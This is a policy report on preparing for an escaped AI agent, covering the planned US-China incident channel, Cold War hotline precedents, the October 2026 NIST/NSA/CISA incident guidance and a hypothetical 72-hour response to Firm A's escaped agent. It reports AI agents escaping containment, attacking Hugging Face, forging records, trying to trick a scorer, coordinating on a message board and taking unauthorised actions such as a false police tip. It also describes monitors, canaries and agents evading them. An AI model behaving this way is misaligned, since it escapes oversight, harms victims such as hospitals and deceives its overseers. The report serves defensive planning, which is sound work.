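The agreement grew out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round on AI in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the two sides wanted formal lines of communication, including an emergency hotline, so that they could reach a common view of major risks such as out-of-control agents.

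Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments issued statements as he left. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials kept using "AI". The difference could cause trouble if a duty officer assumed that "super intelligence" excluded any system less capable than a human expert.

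At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). So they may eventually have two lines that could carry a warning about an AI attacking military computers.

In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list the work on testing and human control.

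Bessent's description does not cover the case where a country has been attacked and does not know whose AI is responsible. Hugging Face was in that position for about a week in July. If a similar company in China were attacked, Chinese officials would need to use the channel to ask whose AI was responsible, before any American official knew there was something to report.

### What Shenzhen added

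Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI; the United States had not yet published its account when this was reported (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what this meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o*). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

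The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but without a text it will be harder to hold either side to it. It also concerns what commanders allow their own systems to do, so it offers little help with an AI that no commander controls.

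聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due later in the month. In an emergency, the officials' work on the channel will matter more than the leaders' principles, because a duty officer cannot act on an undefined guardrail.

### When to send a warning

EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify which incidents would count, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

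Analysts interviewed by VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

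| Event | If unauthorised access requires a warning | If serious harm requires a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An American agent shuts down a hospital in Shanghai | Warning | Warning |
| An American agent enters a Chinese government website but does no damage | Warning | No warning |
| An escaped American AI pays for a Chinese server and waits | No warning | No warning |

The access threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also more of them. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a British organisation's count of 306 loss-of-control incidents in July. If one in twenty had involved both countries, the channel would have carried about 15 warnings that month. A small office could handle that many, though the number might grow quickly.

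Neither threshold covers the third case, when the AI may be easiest to stop. The governments could make loss of control itself a trigger, with a warning due once a developer knew that copies of its model were running on machines it could not switch off. This would require a government to admit a failure before anybody had noticed any harm, but it would give the other country a chance to prevent that harm.

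According to Huxiu, the two sides have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China does not want the other side to define it alone. If each government decided for itself, it could stay silent about an embarrassing incident. Requiring both to agree would be worse during an attack, because they could argue while the AI spread. A sensible compromise would be a short list of events that always require a warning, with either side free to warn about other events too.

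Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides potential incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She says a warning should quickly reach both leaders if it concerns nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her categories make sense for deciding what to do later, but a government should not have to specify which one applies in its first message, since the players in RAND's exercise could not have done so for the first week.

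### From a company's logs to a foreign server

Triolo argues that both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The argument is strong because American officials cannot pass on a warning they have not received. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so American officials could not have warned of that attack any earlier, even with the best rules for the channel. Some existing and proposed reporting duties also give companies days to file the first notice. Until those duties improve, victims may often give the first warning.

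The United States would also have to pass warnings between its own offices. Emil Michael, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, is building the system through which AI companies will warn the government, while Bessent has led the talks with China. If the Treasury ran the incident channel, a report that reached Michael's staff on a Saturday night would have to reach the Treasury too. Huxiu reported that China had not named an office to run its end of the channel.

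A warning can reach the right country but not the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Triolo expects an AI channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. These staff would be better than diplomats at checking a list of server addresses, but they would need authority to wake a minister or call a hosting company.

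The two sides must also decide what to share. Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. If Firm A's agent were running in Shenzhen, the server's address and the times of its connections might be enough at first. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during times of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. A government that used a warning to find and exploit an unpatched flaw would probably not receive another warning.

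Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that the countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert. An American official who sends a server's address might expect Chinese engineers to isolate the server, preserve its contents and report what they find. The Chinese official who receives it might think acknowledging the message is enough. The Americans could then mistake a difference in procedure for a refusal to help.

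### Does rivalry leave room for more?

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, although he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

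Events in November support McGuire's caution. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it rents abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. After the summit Bessent still called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing has less reason to agree to this if it expects safety talks to become another way of holding it back.

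The leaders still met and discussed AI three days after the new chip restrictions. Huxiu reports that the September talks went ahead less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. The governments seem able to keep narrow talks about accidents separate from their larger dispute, at least while neither is facing an emergency.

Even modest talks could help governments judge each other's warnings. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin by comparing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would let staff on each side learn which of the other's warnings tend to be right, which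 would help when they had to decide within an hour whether to switch off part of a data centre.

### The Cold War hotline

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people often compare the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install it in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It gave each leader a quick way to explain what his forces were doing.

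Leaders cannot give the same kind of assurance about models that private firms run. If the company attacked on 12 July had been Chinese, Xi might have asked Trump whether the intruder was American. Trump's officials could have checked with the military and the intelligence agencies and honestly answered no. They would have been wrong, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know that either. China would have learned the truth eight days later and might reasonably have concluded that the Americans had lied.

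A better answer would have been that no government agency was responsible and that officials were checking with the developers. That check would be useful only if the American office could reach each developer's security staff immediately. Even then, OpenAI might have needed a sample of the intruder's files to recognise the agents as its own. China's government has more control over its companies, but it faces the same problem if the companies' engineers do not know what their agents are doing.

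A less famous Cold War agreement resembles the planned AI channel more closely. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and to make every effort to render their own weapon harmless. The promise to notify would suit an escaped AI well, but the promise to disarm assumes that the owner can still reach the weapon. An American government might need Chinese help to stop an American model running in China.

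A warning about an escaped AI is in one way more useful than a warning about an accidental missile launch, which leaves the receiving government able to do little except hold its fire. A government given the address of a server can examine the server and switch it off, so it does not have to take the warning entirely on trust.

The channel would still work only if somebody answered. The United States and China have had a defence hotline since 2008, but after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call between the defence ministers. Leaders may refuse to talk out of anger or to show displeasure. A technical office that exchanged server addresses every week would be easier to keep open, provided its staff could continue when the politicians stopped speaking.

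### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before something goes badly wrong. In their March 2026 paper for the British think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that an AI crisis could briefly make cooperation possible, and that governments should prepare for that moment. Their recommendations include three kinds of preparation relevant to an AI's escape.

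Governments could draft agreements now and bring them into force when a crisis makes them politically possible. The Chatham House chapter on preparation proposes settling an agreement's scope, main duties and language in advance. It says the agreement should have separable parts, so that governments could choose those that fit the crisis, and should use existing enforcement bodies. The chapter's example is a 2016 amendment that phases down a group of greenhouse gases. The United States had drafted the amendment years before other countries were ready to accept it.

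The second proposal is for diplomatic back-channels that let decision-makers talk privately during an emergency. Chatham House expects large international meetings to be too slow for this, although they can help governments agree on terms beforehand.

Chatham House also proposes networks of technical experts, with teams from allied countries that could help diagnose the problem and coordinate the response. It cites WannaCry, a malicious program that infected computers around the world in May 2017. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped its spread within hours by registering a web address he had found in its code. The American government did not publicly blame North Korea until December. The case suggests that experts can contain some attacks long before governments agree on who is responsible, though an escaped AI may not have a similar weakness.

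The paper is mainly about the rules that might follow a crisis, so some of its examples, such as phasing down greenhouse gases over decades, are too slow for a response measured in hours. Chatham House also accepts that political will would determine whether anyone used a prepared draft.

The international response to the Chernobyl disaster is a more encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. By September, governments had adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The other sets terms for assistance, including who directs the foreign helpers, who pays and how to protect confidential information. Negotiators worked quickly partly because they started from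 existing International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines.

An equivalent assistance agreement for AI would settle questions that could otherwise delay help to the hospitals in the Firm A example. Under the nuclear convention, the country that asks for help directs it on its own territory. French officials might let American engineers into a data centre more readily on those terms. But the Chernobyl conventions came too late to help with that accident, so governments would need to bring at least the warning and assistance parts of an AI agreement into force before an escape.

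### What allies already share

The United States and its allies have much more practice at warning and assisting one another than the United States and China do. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) exchange intelligence every day and often publish joint warnings about hackers. Six of their cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents in May, but it does not include a procedure for governments to follow if an agent escapes.

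The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Its members have tested models together, so their staff know one another and have compared methods. Chatham House considers the network the best starting point for allied response teams. The network would first need a formal emergency role, money and people on duty at night.

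A shared duty office would also be simpler than separate lines between every pair of members, because connecting the ten founders would take ten lines instead of 45. But an escaped AI could cut off everyone by disabling that office, so members would still need direct contacts as a backup.

| Arrangement | What already works | What is missing for an escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | An agreement to create it | Published triggers, staff and procedures |
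| Five Eyes | Routine sharing of intelligence and cyber warnings | A public procedure for tracing and stopping a model |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint testing and contacts between experts | An emergency mandate and a duty rota |
| European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve | Private responders on call for serious cyber incidents | Assured access to the developer's knowledge and logs |

Existing cyber arrangements could be the most useful in the first hours, because officials might treat the escape as an ordinary intrusion. The European Union's cybersecurity reserve sends specialists from approved companies when a member state needs help. These specialists could isolate machines and restore data without knowing that an AI was behind the attack. Predicting where the AI would go next would be harder unless Firm A's engineers joined them.

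Chatham House suggests that the United Nations' Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, without waiting for a treaty. In an emergency, such an office could also pass warnings between countries that have no direct line to each other.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments are outside the closest groups and have no frontier developer to call. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology. Their governments may hesitate to accuse a leading company in the country that supplies them of losing control of a model, especially if they fear losing technology they would need to defend themselves.

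A government dealing with an escaped AI would probably first get practical help from an ally with a strong cyber agency. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in July 2022, a team from US Cyber Command spent about three months looking for intruders in Albanian networks at the government's invitation. Albania had the advantage of belonging to NATO. A non-aligned country might have to choose between American and Chinese teams. Whichever power it turned down might suspect the other of gaining access to the country's secrets while removing the AI.

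Such countries could also lose out even if the US–China channel worked well. Suppose American officials warned Beijing about copies of Firm A's agent in Shenzhen, and both governments knew that the agent had also reached servers in Ghana. Neither government has said publicly that it would tell Ghana. Ghanaian engineers could be the last to learn about the copies, and if their servers kept running, the agent might use them to return to both countries.

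## What should a response plan agreed in advance contain?

A plan written before an escape could settle who calls Ghana and who takes the call there. The published plans are rarely that detailed. They are most useful to a developer that wants to monitor and stop its own agents, and they become vague about what to do once an agent is on somebody else's machine.

### The US guidance of October 2026

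The most detailed official plan is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. NSA (2026) posted its own notice four days later. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) trace the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans.

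In a control incident, agents take "uninstructed" actions that breach explicit or implicit limits. A near miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review, the agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and spending money without authorisation. If Firm A's agent quietly rented a server with the firm's money, that could be a control incident even if the agent had not yet broken into anything.

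The ten practices fall into five stages. The right-hand column compares them with what happened at OpenAI in July.

| Stage | What the operator should do | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1–2) | Limit what agents can reach, expect them to find the gaps, hold drills, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk | Agents got out through an internal package service they were allowed to use |
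| Detect (3–4) | Monitor the model, its software, the machines and the network; keep agents away from the logs; test the monitors | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff let the run continue |
| Respond (5–6) | Preserve evidence, stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel credentials | Staff found the last running version of the model family nine days after containment began |
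| Recover (7) | Rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later |
| Report (8–10) | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link while discussing stolen credentials |

Several of the practices assume that the agent is working against its monitors. Operators should plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. They should treat the text an agent produces as a possible attack on the monitor reading it, and check their findings with models from outside the agent's family. The agencies also tell operators to watch in particular for agents copying model weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it, because either could turn a misbehaving agent into an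 escaped one.

The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. If engineers train a model not to repeat the behaviour that a monitor caught, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead.

They also suggest replaying an incident to test the new controls, but participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that an AI can behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An operator can test its new monitors on the recorded actions, but the agent may not repeat those actions if it is run again.

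CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, says the voluntary guidance is particularly for organisations that train or test unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy agents can use it too. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give developers a strong reason to follow them.

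### Victims, and the word "uninstructed"

The owners of attacked systems get much less help. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, says in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so they were outside the NIST document's main audience.

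This criticism is fair about preparation but less so about notification. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. In July, that would have covered the owner of the hijacked application on Modal, who would still have had to work out what to do with the transcripts.

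A notice can also come too late to be useful. The op-ed reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Services Australia heard from OpenAI after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. On that schedule, the police would have had 18 days left to examine theirs and Services Australia six, while the three companies would have had no logs left from the day of the break-in.

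Another problem is that the definition of a control incident is hard to apply on the first night. It excludes instructed actions, and the agencies count an action as instructed if the operator "or any adversarial source" directed it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page, and Firm A's agent reads them and attacks a hospital, that is a prompt injection and falls outside the definition. The distinction is sensible when investigators are working out the cause, but the hospital sees the same logins either way, and Firm A may have to read transcripts for days before it finds the hidden instructions.

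The Open Secure AI Alliance, the industry group behind the SAFE reporting proposal, takes a more practical approach. Its draft guidelines, quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), state that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An emergency plan should use the same rule for its trigger and leave the question of who instructed the agent for later. SAFE's timetable is less suitable. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, but would have four business days to send SAFE their first report. If Firm A discovered the escape on a Friday evening, it could wait until the following Thursday to report it to SAFE.

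### Four proposals and an older playbook

Somani and colleagues found gaps in detection, escalation and containment. To close them, they recommend that governments track computing resources, that developers rehearse how they escalate a warning, and that containment measures be fast and flexible. They also propose protected channels through which developers' employees could raise concerns. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI's leaders learn about the agents' message board in June. Somani and colleagues ask governments and developers to agree first on a definition and criteria for an emergency, rather than setting the trigger themselves.

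Gruetzemacher has a more developed scheme with three levels. The first separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Only the costly cases call for a response plan, since no response would work in the impossible ones. To prepare for the impossible cases, he recommends changing infrastructure beforehand so that an AI could not put itself beyond reach, which he calls resilience. One example is a human-controlled physical switch that rapidly shuts down energy infrastructure.

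At the second level, he divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial. In an accidental case, systems have got out of hand without trying to, for example because many agents are competing for resources faster than people can follow. He would respond with circuit-breakers, automatic stops like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. In an adversarial case, an AI is deliberately resisting control, and he would escalate step by step with approval from national security officials. The third level matches each type to measures in his three severity classes. A Class 0 circuit-breaker might be an automatic kill switch in one facility, while a Class 2 one would shut down systems in several countries.

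Defenders would have to know which type they were facing. That would have been hard in July, when the agents forged some records but seem mostly to have been trying to trick a scorer. A circuit-breaker that reset quickly would have been a bad choice, because a different model later used what the agents had left behind. It would be safer to trip the breaker automatically and let people decide when to reset it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection, verification and geopolitics out of his framework, so it offers little help with deciding when to reset the breaker or persuading a foreign government to join.

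*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes measures for China that would start earlier. Developers would announce which dangerous capabilities they test for, what result would call for a stronger response, and which security measures they would then adopt. They would repeat the tests at set intervals so the authorities could track the danger. These measures cover prevention and warning, the first two phases of China's emergency system. If Firm A had such a plan, responders would already know whether its model could copy itself to another server, but they would still have to find the server.

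Apollo Research also concentrates on prevention. Its playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), describes a state of vulnerability in which an AI has the means to do great harm and would need only a malfunction or a bad goal to cause it. They would restrict where people deploy AI systems and what those systems can reach and do, to avoid reaching that state. If society reached it anyway, they would try to hold off disaster indefinitely through deployment policies, testing, monitoring and emergency response.

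CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 is the oldest of the six. CISA describes it as a guide to sharing information voluntarily with the agency and its partners. Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the working definition NIST shares with the playbook treats AI as the victim or target. Eighteen months after the playbook came out, however, an AI carried out an attack.

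### The six plans compared

A dash means that the plan's main recommendations contain nothing specific on the point.

| | US guidance, October 2026 | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher | *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* | Apollo Research | CISA playbook, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits | Criteria for governments and developers to agree | Regaining control would be extremely costly | A model reaches a set capability threshold | Society becomes vulnerable to serious loss of control | A cyber incident affecting an AI system |
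| Lead authority | The operator's own leaders | — | National security officials for escalating measures | The developer, for its tests and safeguards | — | CISA coordinates but does not command |
| Duties of rival firms | Share lessons voluntarily | Improve coordination | — | — | — | Share information voluntarily |
| Model access | Check findings with another family of models | — | Use defensive AI in Class 0 | — | — | — |
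| Cross-border contact | — | Better coordination among governments, developers and safety institutes | A coordinated international response in Class 1 | — | — | Sharing with partners |
| Drills | Yes, for operators | Regular exercises for developers | — | Regular capability tests | — | Grew out of two exercises |
| Ending the emergency | Restart agents after verifying containment | — | Remove the threat before lifting containment | — | — | — |

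None of the six appears to name an official who could settle a dispute between two companies, or to commit a rival developer to lend anything. A hospital would not learn from them how to get a model that will read its attack records. The October guidance has the strictest rule for ending a response, but it covers when an operator may restart its own agents, not what happens when Firm A thinks the danger has passed and a hosting company in another country disagrees.

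A plan that filled these gaps could fit on a few pages:

- **Trigger.** A developer, hosting company or victim raises an *alert* when it finds signs of an agent running where its operator cannot promptly stop it. The alert becomes an *emergency* when a second organisation confirms this from its own records.
- **Lead authority.** A duty officer at CISA sets the order of work. Owners can isolate their own machines without asking.
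- **Rival firms.** Each frontier developer names engineers who will join a call within an hour. The firms sign the confidentiality and antitrust terms now.
- **Model access.** Hospitals and other likely victims hold dormant accounts with reduced-safeguard access, which the developer switches on at the duty officer's request.
- **Cross-border contact.** Every participating country names an office that answers at night and can reach its hosting companies.
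- **Drills.** Participants rehearse twice a year, at least once with false logs.
- **Ending.** The duty officer declares the emergency over when two organisations with separate records have found no trace of the AI for, say, 14 days. Owners can reconnect machines earlier, a few at a time.

CISA would need money and staff for this. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency has shrinking resources and a smaller role, and that former officials doubt it can help utilities and banks prepare. If the government does not rebuild it, the duty officer might have nobody to send. Hosting companies would also have to accept the plan. Participants at NIST's workshop wanted contracts to state what vendors are responsible for and when they must notify others. Large customers could insist on such terms without waiting for Congress.

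The drills should measure the time lost when one organisation hands a problem to another. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical exercise in which an analyst spots an intruder using a stolen account, but nobody stops the intruder. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the notice to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence needed to act.

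### Firm A's first 72 hours, as things stand

Suppose copies of Firm A's agent, with its weights, are running on rented servers in Virginia, Lyon and Shenzhen, and have got into the computer systems of American hospitals that are customers of Firm B. The response is timed from when Firm A's staff realise this. That makes today's arrangements look better than they are, because it leaves out the time before the staff realise, and OpenAI took a long time to recognise its own agents in July.

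| Hours | Likely events | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Firm A stops its own tests and cancels the credentials it controls, but cannot stop the rented servers | Evidence: OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping tests on 19 July |
| 6–24 | Firm A's lawyers discuss what it may tell Firm B; the Virginia host suspends the account after a phone call | Inference: the host's contract probably allows it, but nobody has to make the call |
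| By 24 | Firm A warns a suitable authority that patients are in danger | Evidence: California sets this deadline if death or serious injury is imminent. Inference: the law covers this case |
| 24–48 | Commercial models refuse to read the hospitals' attack records | Evidence: this happened to Hugging Face. Inference: most hospitals could not run an open-weight model instead |
| By 48 | Firm A notifies the EU's AI Office | Evidence: the voluntary Code sets this deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Inference: Firm A has signed it, and the hospitals' trouble qualifies |
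| 24–72 | The FBI and CISA each contact the hospitals; French officials look for a legal basis; a warning to China passes between offices in Washington | Evidence: the agencies divide the work this way. Inference: all the delays |
| 72 | The Lyon and Shenzhen copies are still running, and one returns to Virginia with a stolen password | Inference |

Most people in this version do their jobs properly. Firm A meets its deadlines, and the Virginia host acts within a day. They still fail to stop the agent because they act at different times, and because the hospitals don't learn which passwords it has until it has used them.

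### The same 72 hours with a plan

This version is all inference, since nobody has tried such a plan against an escaped AI. In the first hour, Firm A's duty engineer sends the three hosts, Firm B and CISA a short notice listing server addresses and stolen credentials. The lawyers approved the form months ago. The hospitals immediately start cancelling the stolen credentials, and Firm B's engineers search their customers' logs for the same traces. They find some by the fourth hour, so the alert becomes an emergency.

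The duty officer then has to decide whether each host should disconnect its server at once or wait for the others. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. If all three hosts act together after six hours, there will on average be about 4.2 copies by then, about 1.2 of them on machines nobody knows about. If the Virginia host acts immediately and the others follow six hours later, the number of unknown copies falls to about 0.8. But if the remaining copies notice the first cut-off and spread twice as fast, the number of unknown copies rises to 2.

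OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board, so copies of Firm A's agent might well notice. Waiting a few hours is then reasonable if the hospitals can isolate their own machines in the meantime. Waiting a day for a slow government would be a mistake, because the three copies would have become 12 by then, even without any alarm.

The French office gets the Lyon server disconnected within the agreed hour. The Chinese office acknowledges the warning and asks for the times of the server's connections, but does not say whether it has acted. The duty officer asks hospitals and network companies to block the Shenzhen address. This is a poor substitute for disconnecting the server, since the agent can connect through another machine, but it delays the agent a little.

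On the second day, the hospitals use their standby accounts to search for what the agent left behind. Disconnecting a machine is not enough, because an agent may hold permissions in several connected services, as the NIST workshop participants warned. One hospital finds that the agent authorised a new application to read the hospital's email. Firm B's model checks what Firm A's model finds, and people spend much of the night investigating false alarms.

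At 72 hours, the American and French servers are off, the hospitals have replaced their stolen credentials, and some wards are using their normal systems again. Nobody knows how many copies remain, and the Shenzhen server may still be on. The plan saved perhaps a day and a half of phone calls and legal review. It did little to speed up the search for hidden copies, the slowest part of the work in both versions.

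### Will the plan be out of date?

Plans for AI can go out of date quickly, as the CISA playbook shows. Contact lists go out of date fastest, but somebody can check every telephone number in an afternoon. Legal terms and the choice of who decides should last longer. The plan should mostly leave out a model's technical details, because Firm A can supply current ones during an incident.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) answers this worry by pointing to counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where people prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. These examples suggest that contacts and authority can be settled in advance, but they are less reassuring about speed. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold faster than people can react.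 If an escape took minutes, a plan that began with a conference call would be too slow, so some local stops need to be automatic.

NIST is considering an addition to its core incident response guide that would cover AI misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It also plans a standing community whose work could include exercises. Regular revisions like this would help keep a plan current, but they wouldn't ensure that anyone had rehearsed it.

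### False alarms and slow triggers

A fixed trigger can go off too often or too late. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more of their systems than necessary if they cannot tell how far an incident has spread. But if the trigger requires clear proof, staff may wait for it while the agent spreads.

Using two stages reduces the first problem. Suppose monitors record 1,000 unusual events, of which five are real escapes. An alert rule that catches 95% of the escapes and wrongly flags 2% of the other events will produce about 25 alerts, of which about one in five will be real. That is acceptable if an alert leads only to some telephone calls and the isolation of a few machines. If a second organisation's records then confirm 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about five alerts will become emergencies, of which about four will be real.

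However, about one escape in seven would not become an emergency straight away. The people watching those cases should keep watching, and any owner should be free to act before the trigger requires it. The Institute for Security and Technology grades its warning signs by severity, which suits its expectation that control will be lost gradually. A plan could do the same, so that several weak signs from different companies would together justify an alert.

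### Does preparation excuse risky development?

A developer with a good emergency plan might feel freer to run dangerous tests, and a government might accept the plan as a substitute for slowing down. Critics could cite Gruetzemacher, who recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than a pause. Politicians who have that easier option may never agree to a pause.

If a plan cuts the harm from an escape by 40%, it is still worth having unless it makes firms so careless that escapes become more than two-thirds more likely. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found little sign that seat belts made people drive carelessly enough to cancel out the benefit, as economists had once argued. This is only partly reassuring, because a careless driver may be hurt in the crash, while the worst consequences of an escape from Firm A would fall on hospital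 patients rather than on the firm.

The October guidance could also protect developers who run tests that should never have started. If courts treat its ten practices as the benchmark for reasonable behaviour, a developer that followed them all could have a respectable defence. The agencies ask senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run begins, but those leaders are also trying to beat their competitors.

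A plan can counter this by making risky tests more expensive for the developer and harder to run. Firm A could have to reimburse hospitals and hosting companies for the costs of the response, even if it followed every practice. It could also have to pass a recent drill, judged by outsiders, before testing an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. A firm that couldn't reach its hosting companies at two in the morning during the drill would have to postpone the test.
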